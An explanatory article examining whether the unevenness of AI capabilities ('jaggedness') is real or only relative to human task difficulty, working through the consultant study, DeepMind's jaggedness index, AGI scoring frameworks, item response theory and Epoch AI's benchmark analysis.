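# Is AI jaggedness only relative to human task difficulty?

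## What "jagged" means and the claim that it depends on human difficulty

AI jaggedness is unevenness in an AI system's performance across tasks. People mostly use the word about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. A model may solve a mathematics problem that defeats most graduates and then get a question wrong that a child would get right. People disagree about what this unevenness is. Some think it belongs to the system and comes from how it learned. Others think that any two kinds of mind with different strengths look uneven to each other, and that AI looks jagged only because people judge it by what they find hard themselves.

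### Where the word comes from

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had access to GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks that took a new shoe from first idea to press release. The rest used a spreadsheet and interview notes to tell a chief executive which brand had the most room to grow. On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, went 25.1% faster and produced better answers. On the brand case, they did worse than those without it. The paper's journal version, published in March 2026 according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI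 got the case right, against 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues pictured GPT-4's abilities as a territory with a ragged border. Some tasks lie inside it, while others, "though seemingly similar in difficulty level", lie outside. The similarity is judged by human perception. According to a note to the diagram in the journal version, the dashed line marks tasks of "roughly equal perceived difficulty to human knowledge workers". Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, explains the same line as tasks that seem similarly difficult "to us". Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the paper, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that AI ability did not map well onto "our human intuition of the difficulty of the task".

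The experiment supports a narrower claim than the phrase suggests. Professionals at the firm designed the two sets of tasks to be of comparable complexity, and the researchers then adjusted and pretested them until one was within GPT-4's abilities and the other was outside them. The result shows that such pairs of tasks exist, but not how common they are. The experiment also measured people working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone. The claim that the tasks were equally difficult rests on the designers' judgement. Graders marked the shoe answers from 1 to 10 and the brand case as right or wrong, so the scores cannot show that the consultants found the two equally hard.

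"Jagged intelligence" is a phrase from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a post of 25 July 2024. Three minutes later, Mollick replied with a link to the consultant study, and Karpathy answered that maybe he had come across it before. O'Toole thinks Karpathy probably borrowed from it. Karpathy's examples included models that could solve complex mathematics problems but got it wrong when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The full post, *Jagged Intelligence*, adds models that can identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but cannot tell whether two circles overlap. Karpathy was more careful than many of the people who repeated him, writing that some things work extremely well "by human standards" and some fail catastrophically, "again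 by human standards".

A more recent pair of results shows how much depends on those three words. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, recalls that systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. When he asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

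Now take the human ratings out of the story. What remains is five problems solved, one unsolved and a wrong answer about a car, and nothing in that list is strange. It becomes strange when the reader adds that almost nobody can do the Olympiad problems and almost everybody can see that the car has to come along to its own repair. (Metz does not say that the same models did both, so the contrast is within AI at large more than within one system. Newer models may well get the car question right: Alex Imas, an economist whom Metz interviewed, thinks that the valleys are closing.)

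### Tasks, profiles and baselines

A *task* is anything with a result that someone can mark, and a *score* is the mark, such as a percentage, a grade or a count of moves. A system's *capability profile* is the list of its scores on a stated set of tasks. A *baseline* is the performance that an evaluator compares each score with, and the *reference population* is the group that supplies it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, the profile covers ten cognitive faculties, and evaluators place a system on each by the percentage of a human sample it outperforms.

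Human difficulty also depends on which humans are chosen as the reference population. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) names two obvious candidates, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. A model that is better at programming than most adults may still be worse than most programmers.

Some made-up numbers show what a change of baseline can do. Group B is some other kind of mind.

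| Task | System | People | Group B | System minus people | System minus Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80 | 60 | 85 | +20 | −5 |
| Summarising | 60 | 60 | 65 | 0 | −5 |
| Reading clocks | 40 | 60 | 45 | −20 | −5 |

The system looks jagged compared with people because it scores higher at algebra and lower at clock-reading. It looks even compared with Group B, which scores slightly higher on every task by the same margin. Group B would see people as jagged, since people score 25 points lower than Group B at algebra and 15 points higher at clock-reading. But these differences are only meaningful if 20 points of algebra and 20 points of clock-reading are the same amount of ability, and nothing in the table guarantees that.

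### Three things people call jagged

People use "jagged" to mean several things, and an argument about one meaning may not apply to the others.

Sometimes "jagged" means that a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey grants that people are jagged relative to each other, but worries that AI might be jagged "in an alien way" that existing institutions cannot handle. In this sense, a system that had the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth, however uneven people's abilities are.

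Sometimes "jagged" means unequal success on equally difficult tasks, as in the frontier diagram. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the term similarly in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, to describe excellent results on certain problems and surprising failures on similar ones. This sense compares a system's results with each other. It involves people only if they decide which tasks are similar or equally hard.

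Sometimes "jagged" refers to failures that a user cannot predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the imperfections of generative AI as local and opaque. A model can answer one prompt correctly and give a confident wrong answer to a nearly identical one, and a small change in phrasing or formatting can change whether the answer is correct.

One of these can easily occur without another. A pocket calculator of the 1960s did arithmetic faster than any accountant but could do nothing else that an accountant does. Its profile was very unlike a human's, yet its limits surprised nobody. A language model could match the average person's score on every test in a battery and still fail on particular questions that no user would have predicted. And if difficulty could be graded without reference to people, people would very likely succeed unevenly on equally difficult tasks,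 even though their profile is human by definition.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses the word even more broadly. Its examples include larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain benchmarks, and accuracy that falls as a model spends more steps on a problem. The dispute about human difficulty is mostly not about these findings, which concern the effects of changing a model's size or effort.

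### The argument that jaggedness is relative

Alberto Romero gives an unusually full version of the relative view in *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge. He starts from a popular drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo, in which human ability is a circle and AI is an irregular blob that grows until it covers the circle. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, redrew the AI as a star whose spikes lengthen while its valleys stay deep. He then redrew the human as a star too.

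Romero's explanation draws on the zoologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that every organism lives in its own bubble of what it can perceive and act upon. People see their abilities as a circle because they chose which abilities to list. A bat would centre the drawing on echolocation and flight, and would see humans as a jagged species that bumps into walls at night. Karpathy reprinted a version of Fraser's drawing in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) and liked its reminder that human intelligence "is also jagged in its own different way".

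In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. To call a profile uneven is to compare performance on different tasks.
2. That comparison needs a common scale of difficulty.
3. The only scale available is human difficulty.
4. On another mind's scale, the verdict would differ.

Therefore unevenness is not a property of the system itself.

Step 1 looks true by definition, since a single score cannot be uneven, but it doesn't specify what counts as a different task. If a model solves a problem and then fails on a reworded version of it, we are comparing two versions of one task, and it may make little sense to ask which is harder.

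The argument for step 2 is that raw scores alone show little about which subjects a system is better at. Suppose a system gets 80% on a history test and 60% on a geometry test. Easier questions could have raised the geometry score, so concluding that the system is weaker at geometry requires some way to compare the difficulty of the two tests.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and current practice gives that step some support. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which test-takers have to work out the rules and goal of each environment for themselves. Scoring starts with the number of actions a system took to finish each level, which doesn't depend on human performance. The benchmark's measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, then turns this count into a score by comparing it with a human baseline for each level. Such evidence shows which scale testers use, but it doesn't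 show that they had no alternative, as step 3 requires.

Step 4 rests partly on the empirical assumption that different kinds of minds find different tasks hard. If they all found the same tasks hard, the choice of scale would make no difference. The bat example suggests that they differ. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) raises a related doubt about the common definition of artificial general intelligence as an AI that can do everything a human can do, questioning whether humans are truly general.

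Karpathy's 2024 post contains the opposite intuition. He wrote that in the human brain, a lot of knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell likewise writes in The Yale Review that one kind of human skill can often predict similar skills. If so, people's abilities might really be smoother than AI's, rather than just seeming so to us. This evidence is hard to interpret, though. A correlation across people means that those who beat other people on one test tend to beat other people on the next, so it is already defined relative to a human population.

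### How much the conclusion claims

Two people can accept all four steps and still mean quite different things by the conclusion.

On the mildest reading, the claim is only about the meaning of the word "jagged". Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", and if people define it that way, it depends on humans by definition. Little follows from this, because an opponent can drop the word and ask the same question about unevenness.

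A stronger reading is that every available measure of unevenness refers to human performance somewhere. One good counterexample would refute this claim, and because it covers only the measures that exist now, a new measure could make it false later.

The strongest reading is that there is no fact about how uneven a model is apart from humans. Asking how jagged a model is in itself would be like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where. Neither of the milder readings establishes this, because measuring something on a human scale does not make it a fact about humans. Builders once measured length in forearms, for example, but length does not depend on forearms. Step 3 would have to be the claim that no other scale could exist, which is much stronger than the claim that nobody has one yet. Even then, the argument seems to show only that unevenness is relative to some reference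 mind, and humans are one candidate among many.

Romero does not quite go that far. He writes in The Algorithmic Bridge that every creature's abilities look like a circle from its own standpoint but like a weird star "from the objective point of view of the universe". This suggests that the star shape is a fact about the creature.

Each step needs to be tested separately because each requires a different kind of evidence. The measurement reading of step 3 is the easiest place to start, because researchers have written formulas for jaggedness and we can check which baseline they use.

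## Measuring unevenness against human performance

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a formula that turns a model's capability profile into a single number, the jaggedness index, or J. The first step of the formula uses human test results, so J fits the claim that human difficulty is the only scale available. The formula is simple enough to recalculate by hand, so readers can check how much of a model's J comes from the model and how much comes from the human test results.

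### The jaggedness index

An evaluator starts with a list of tasks and gives them to the model and to a group of people. The list can come from a theory of mental abilities, from practical skills such as writing and coding, or from records of what people use AI for. For each task the evaluator needs the model's score x, the people's average score μ and their standard deviation σ, which is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. These give a z-score:

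z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the human average, and −1 means that it is one below.

A model can beat people by so much on one task that the result would outweigh the rest of the profile. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit C. If C is 3, z-scores of 12 and −12 become 3 and −3. They admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human landmark, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of about 2.3) or the 99.9th (about 3.1).

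J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores, where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score:

J = √[ Σ(z − z̄)² / N ]

If a model is equally far above the human average on every task, or equally far below it, J is 0. The highest possible value of J is C.

The paper gives an example with two Google models and two tests. One test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong secondary-school students. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

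| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.24 (σ = 3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (σ = 22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are about 3.01 apart, so its J is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles, where the older model was weak, so J fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues interpret this as Gemini becoming smoother, but they offer the example only to illustrate the method and leave real estimates to future research.

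This measure uses a human baseline because many worries about the safety and usability of AI concern differences between what people and models can do. Nobody is equally good at everything, so the baseline is the average of a group. Even a group's averages vary across tasks, and a model whose performance varies in the same way counts as smooth.

A model that matched the human averages in the table, 6.24 out of 15 on the AIME (about 42%) and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, would have a J of 0, even though its two scores are more than 20 percentage points apart. A model that got 60% on both would have a J of about 0.49. J therefore measures how far a model's pattern of strengths differs from the human pattern, which is only one of the things people mean by "jagged".

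### How much of J comes from the people

The calculations that follow do not come from the paper. They apply its formula to imaginary test-takers and to other human baselines.

| Imaginary test-taker | AIME | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Three AIME questions wrong | 12 | 1.65 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Everything wrong | 0 | −1.78 | 0% | −2.82 | 0.52 |
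| No AIME questions right, average on puzzles | 0 | −1.78 | 64.2% | 0 | 0.89 |

A system that gets everything right on both tests still has a J of about 0.47, which is determined entirely by the human data. The average contestant gets fewer than half of the AIME questions right, while the average person in the other sample solves almost two thirds of the puzzles, so a perfect AIME score is further above the human average than a perfect puzzle score. If the system got three AIME questions wrong, J would drop to 0.04, and the system would be less uneven by this measure even though it performed worse.

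Any test with a maximum score hides differences at the top, so a system with perfect scores in mathematics and puzzles may still be better at one than the other, and harder tests might reveal the gap. This possibility does not justify J, because J would be 0.47 whether or not the gap existed.

The last row of the table describes a fairly ordinary person, since most adults would probably get little or nothing right on the AIME. This person's J is 0.89, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91, because the example mixes an expert baseline with a general one, taken from different groups of people. Only students who have already done well in another contest can take the AIME, and Morris and colleagues describe its average as an expert one. The ARC-AGI-1 figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do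 small jobs for pay.

Suppose an evaluator made the baselines match by giving the AIME to ordinary adults, who averaged 1 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be 12.2 standard deviations above them, which the clip would reduce to 3. Its J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.01, although it had answered the same questions correctly. J would now also depend on the clipping limit, C. It would be about 1.66 with C at 2.3 and about 2.06 with C at 3.1.

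A different comparison group could turn a strength into a weakness. If the group were Olympiad medallists with an average of 14.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AIME score would have a z-score of −2.6, and mathematics would become its worse subject.

Results depend on the test conditions as well as on who takes the test. LeGris and colleagues gave each participant up to three attempts at a puzzle, and their 64.2% average counts a success on any attempt. On the first attempt alone, people solved an average of 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. Using that baseline would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's J from 1.50 to 1.14. Access to tools could also matter. Morris and colleagues compare models with unaided people, but they point out that calculators and search engines could substantially change the results of both models and people.

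The example also uses a standard deviation that doesn't measure what the formula requires. LeGris and colleagues calculated a success rate for each of 400 puzzles, then took the average and standard deviation of those rates. Their 22.8 points therefore describe how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, but the formula requires a measure of how much people differ in ability. Morris and colleagues interpret −1.02 as roughly the bottom 16% of people, assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, but a spread across puzzles can't show where a score ranks among people. The participants' own results don't look much like a bell curve either, since 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none, although some of that is luck because each person got only five puzzles. An evaluator could fix this by using a better human sample, without changing the formula.

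Part of the result holds when the baseline changes. The difference between two models' z-scores on the same test is the difference between their scores, divided by σ, because the human average cancels out. With people's first attempts as the baseline, J falls from 1.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.56 for Gemini 3 Pro, a drop of 0.58, compared with about 0.60 in the paper. The finding that the z-scores on the two tests moved closer together therefore depends less on the baseline than either value of J does. But the human average still determines which test a model is worse at, and so whether a big improvement on the puzzles lowers or raises J.

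### Tasks that nobody or everybody can do

J has a different problem when all the people get the same score. Humans cannot sense distance with laser pulses, as the LiDAR sensors on some self-driving cars do. Everyone would get zero on a test of that ability, so the standard deviation would be zero, and calculating the z-score would require dividing by zero.

Morris and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest clipping z-scores to avoid infinite values. But the clipped value has little meaning, because any system with some LiDAR ability would get exactly 3, whether it was mediocre or superb. A system with none would get zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Morris and colleagues also suggest replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's scores from the median score. Extreme scores affect it less, but it is also zero whenever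 more than half of the people score the same.

The same problem arises with tasks that everyone solves. LeGris and colleagues found 22 puzzles in the harder half of ARC-AGI-1 that every participant who tried them solved, and five that nobody solved. Only about ten people tried each puzzle, so somebody else might well solve those five. An evaluator who treated each puzzle as a separate task could not calculate a z-score for any of these 27.

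Easy tasks matter a lot here because they supply the standard examples of jaggedness. Suppose that 99 people in 100 know that they have to take the car to the repair shop. A model that says to walk scores almost 10 standard deviations below the human average, which clipping changes to −3. If the same model solves an Olympiad problem that only one person in 100 can solve, it scores almost 10 standard deviations above the average, which clipping changes to +3. These two answers are enough to give the model a J of 3, the highest value possible under the clipping limit the evaluator chose.

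J can still be useful. If an evaluator uses one sample of people and tasks on which people's scores vary, J consistently measures how much the spread of a model's abilities differs from the spread of those people's abilities. An employer who wants to know where a model will fail in a job designed for people may want this measure. But J is a poor way to tell whether the unevenness is a property of the model.

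### A profile from a theory of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its choice of what to test on people, whom it describes as the only existing example of general intelligence. It does not use z-scores.

Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over many decades by giving people many tests and using a statistical method called factor analysis to find which results go together. If people who do well at one kind of puzzle also tend to do well at another, the two probably draw on a common ability. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from the theory, divide each into narrower ones and adapt human tests for AI.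 Each broad ability contributes at most 10 percentage points to a total "AGI score".

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
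| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues call these profiles highly jagged. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The project's website still listed scores for only these two models in August 2026.

The paper gives no index of unevenness, but the standard deviation of the ten scores, calculated here, is about 2.7 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-5. The newer model is slightly more uneven by this measure, whereas J fell from one Gemini model to the next. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and different tests. GPT-4 also had four scores of zero, and a model that scores low on almost everything can't have very uneven scores.

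This profile uses human performance mainly as a ceiling. A system gets the maximum 10 points for an ability when it can do what a highly proficient, well-educated adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that current AIs are far smarter than well-educated people on some specific tasks, but the profile can only show where a system falls below the human level, not where it exceeds it. A system that matched the reference adult on every ability would have a flat profile, because the scoring gives that adult full points for each one.

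The list of abilities is also based on what humans can do. For example, one of the ten points for speed depends on how quickly the system can move a pointer such as a computer mouse, which can be tested by having it draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Abilities that humans lack, such as echolocation, earn no points.

Factor analysis has a less obvious effect, because it identifies abilities from how people differ. If everyone did equally well on tests of a skill, the method could not pick it out. Yet people are most surprised when a machine lacks a skill that everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues do include common sense under general knowledge, with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4 got full marks for that part. Later chatbots still told a man to walk to the repair shop without his car, so full marks in a category don't rule out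 strange failures inside it.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is one option among many, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because a total score can be misleading. For example, a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

Memory is one area where people disagree about whether a list of human abilities suits a machine. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long text, such as all of a program's code, each time they use it. Someone who cared only about results might say that the model has a different way of remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides a weakness, and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

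If the researchers are right about the long tasks, the weakness doesn't depend much on the human baseline. Any system that has to work for weeks needs a way to keep what it learns, whether or not psychologists found that ability in people. The comparison with humans may have led the researchers to look for the problem, but the evidence for it would be that the system fails at the work. This argument is much weaker for drawing circles with a mouse.

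### Percentiles instead of standard deviations

Google DeepMind's other 2026 document on the subject, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also starts with a list of ten human faculties. Morris and two of her co-authors on the jaggedness paper worked on this one too. Eight of the faculties are basic, such as perception, attention and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of them. The reference population is a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. These adults should get the same instructions and tools as the AI system.

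Rating a system by the percentage of people it outperforms avoids part of the problem with LiDAR, because a system that can do something no person can do outperforms everyone. But a system slightly better than the best person and one vastly better both score 100%, so the profile doesn't show large differences between superhuman abilities.

Percentiles also shrink differences near the top before they reach that limit. If human scores follow a bell curve, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it takes a system past another 34% of people, but moving from two standard deviations above to three takes it past only about 2%. The perfect scores on the AIME and ARC-AGI-1 would fall at roughly the 99th and 94th percentiles, which looks almost flat, although the same answers and human data gave a J of 0.47. Even after choosing which people to compare a system with, an evaluator still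 has to choose how to compare them, and that choice affects how uneven the system looks.

Tasks that everyone can do are again a problem, because if every person gets a question right, a system outperforms nobody whether or not it answers correctly. An evaluator would need a rule for ties, or would have to combine easy questions with harder ones before calculating the percentile. The framework does combine tasks into one score per faculty, and the tasks are meant to include some that are easy for people and hard for AI.

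The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describe three hypothetical systems. When Google announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where it saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking), attention, executive functions such as planning, and social cognition. It planned to announce the winners on 1 June 2026.

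The framework's developers expect AI systems to have abilities that the human list leaves out. They mention LiDAR and direct image generation, which AI systems already have and people lack. They also think some parts of human thinking will probably turn out not to matter for machines. They have already made one exception, for language models' ability to take in text directly, without seeing or touching it. People have no such sense, so the framework only requires a system to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

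All of this supports the claim that evaluators often measure unevenness against people, but it gives much less support to the claim that they have to. Hendrycks and colleagues and the DeepMind framework use human psychology to choose what to test, but J can be calculated for any list of tasks on which the reference group's scores vary. That group could be a set of AI models that took the same tests, and their scores would supply the average and standard deviation in the formula. Some of the tests, such as the AIME, would still be ones that people wrote for teenagers.

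## Replacing the human baseline with a machine one

An evaluator can compute the jaggedness index J with AI models as the reference group and measure people against them. By step 4 of the relative argument, this should change the verdict. It does, but the new verdict is not simply the reverse of the original.

### Swapping the two groups

Suppose people average 50 points on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 on Task 1 and 20 on Task 2. AI models average 80 on Task 1 and 30 on Task 2, with a standard deviation of 5 on both.

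| | z on Task 1 | z on Task 2 | J, without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model against people | +3 | −1 | 2 |
| Average person against models | −6 | +4 | 5 |

Each group's average looks uneven when measured against the other group, but measured against its own group it would have a z-score of 0 on both tasks and a J of 0. The relative view is right about this, although the zeros only reflect arithmetic. Any group's average has a z-score of 0 against that group, even if the group consists of a chess program and a translation program.

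The relative view does not explain why one J is 2 and the other is 5. The gaps in points are the same from either side, 30 on Task 1 and 20 on Task 2. But 30 points is three standard deviations for people and six for models. The models in this example are more alike than the people are, so the same gap counts for more on their scale. (Clipping at 3 would cut the 5 to 3 and leave the 2 alone.)

The mismatch can be more extreme. If the models averaged 60 and 70 instead, they would be exactly one human standard deviation above people on each task, so their J would be 0, which is perfectly smooth. People would be two model standard deviations below the models on Task 1 and four below on Task 2, so their J on the models' scale would be 1, which is jagged. Unlike the distance between two towns, J can depend on which side it is measured from. So the popular claim that any two kinds of mind with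 different strengths look uneven to each other is not strictly true of J.

In the first example, the models beat people on Task 1 and lose to them on Task 2. This stays true under any change of units, because we can compare the two groups on each task separately, without deciding how many points on one task equal a point on the other. But the result only compares the groups with each other, so it doesn't show which of them is uneven.

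### Which question is the odd one?

Exam designers have worked on a similar problem for decades. They call a question an *item*. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) defines an item as showing *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test-takers from two groups have the same underlying ability but different chances of answering it correctly.

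DIF is different from an ordinary gap in ability. If the pupils at one school are better at mathematics, they will tend to do better on every item, and there may be no DIF on any of them. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, also warns that an item with DIF is not automatically unfair. To judge fairness, someone has to look at the item's content and the purpose of the test.

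Many people who call AI jagged mean roughly that models get some questions wrong more often than their general ability predicts. But an evaluator has to estimate that ability from the other questions in the test, and some of those may also be unusually easy or hard for models.

The simplest statistical model of a test, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, makes the problem easy to see. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ:

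P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The formula depends only on the difference between θ and δ, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would have no observable effect.

Bechger and Maris (2014) show in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* that when two groups take the same test, each group's difficulty scale has its own arbitrary zero point. The data can therefore be used to measure how much harder one item is than another within a group, but not to determine whether any single item is harder for one group than for the other.

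Their numerical example has three items, and it works just as well with people and AI models as the two groups:

| Difficulty δ | Car question | Algebra problem | Chemistry problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| For people | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| For models, if the car question is equally hard for both groups | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| For models, if algebra and chemistry are equally hard for both groups | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

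The two rows for models describe the same test results. The last row adds 1.5 to every difficulty and to every model's ability, so every chance of success stays the same. In both rows, a model with a 50% chance on the car question has a 73% chance on the algebra problem and a 62% chance on the chemistry problem.

But in one row models look surprisingly good at algebra and chemistry, while in the other they look more able overall, with a surprising gap at the car question. People who argue about whether AI is a limited technology with a few exceptional abilities or a powerful one with a few odd gaps may be choosing between these two rows, and they can't settle which is right with more test results of the same kind.

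The choice can have practical consequences. In *A Different View on DIF*, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) imagined a short arithmetic test for pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. It included 365 − 277, (4 + 2 × 3) − 7 and a problem about adding fractions. The difficulty of the subtraction problem relative to the other two differed between the groups. A statistician might treat subtraction as the exception because it is one problem against two. A teacher might reply that subtraction is the only problem both groups should find easy, and that the second problem confuses younger pupils who have not learned which operation comes first. Both analyses fit the data equally well, but with the same pass mark, about half of the second group would pass under the statistician's analysis and about 10% under the teacher's.

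Some researchers assume that items with DIF are always a minority. Bechger and Maris call this an opinion that no evidence can prove or disprove, and point out that an item could be in the minority on one test and in the majority on another. Most AI benchmarks contain many more exam problems than questions about taking a car to be repaired, so the majority rule makes the car question look odd, but on a test made up mostly of everyday errands the same rule would make algebra problems look odd.

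Real data show the same instability. Bechger and Maris took six items that 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers had answered and compared trainees from vocational education with those who came straight from secondary school. Three standard methods all found DIF in items 14, 16, 22 and 24. When Bechger and Maris removed items 14 and 16 and repeated the analysis, items 22 and 24 no longer showed DIF, but item 3 did. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) suggest lining up the two groups' scales with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. This gives analysts a consistent rule, but they still have to choose to use it.

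Comparing pairs of items doesn't have this problem. The car question is half a unit easier than the algebra problem for people but one unit harder for models. That reversal of 1.5 units is the same in both rows, whether people or models are the baseline. The standard deviation of the differences between the groups across the three items is also about 0.71 in every case, so the swap is symmetrical, unlike the 2 and 5 in the earlier example. The symmetry comes from Rasch's assumption that chances of success fall with difficulty in the same way in both groups. If models' chances fell more slowly than people's, the two groups would again have different units.

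The pairwise view also weakens step 3 of the relative argument, the claim that human difficulty is the only scale available. Although humans wrote the questions, an evaluator can estimate from models' answers alone that algebra is one unit easier for models than the car question.

Even two groups of humans can differ in which tasks they find harder. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen compared 12-year-olds who took the same 15 items from an intelligence test, 424 on a computer and 572 on paper. The items looked the same in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed between the two groups by far more than chance would explain.

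### How a model looks against other models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model abilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale, which it fits to the models' own scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number based on dozens of benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this number predicts a model's scores on individual benchmarks very well.

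If one ability number per model and one difficulty number per benchmark are enough to predict the scores, then benchmarks rank in largely the same order of difficulty for different models. A typical model would do well on benchmarks below its level and badly on those above it, so its abilities would look even when compared with those of other models.

Researchers have disagreed about how well one number can summarise a model's ability. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses how to describe what AI tests demand, reports that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the tests, which have to be diverse enough for a factor analysis to be informative. It also suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children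 need different tests from adults.

In 2025, Epoch AI tried principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the main ones were fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

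Half is a lot for one component, but it leaves room for unevenness. With standardised scores and equal weights, half of the variation would be between models and the other half would be between the benchmarks within each model's profile. J is the square root of that second half, so a typical model would have a J of about 0.7 against other models. The figure would be 0 if the component explained everything and 1 if it explained nothing. (This is a rough calculation. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from similar models, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.)

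The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at multi-step computer-use tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". These models therefore look somewhat jagged even when compared only with other models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and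 its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. If that is right, models look even when compared with each other partly because rival companies train them for the same things.

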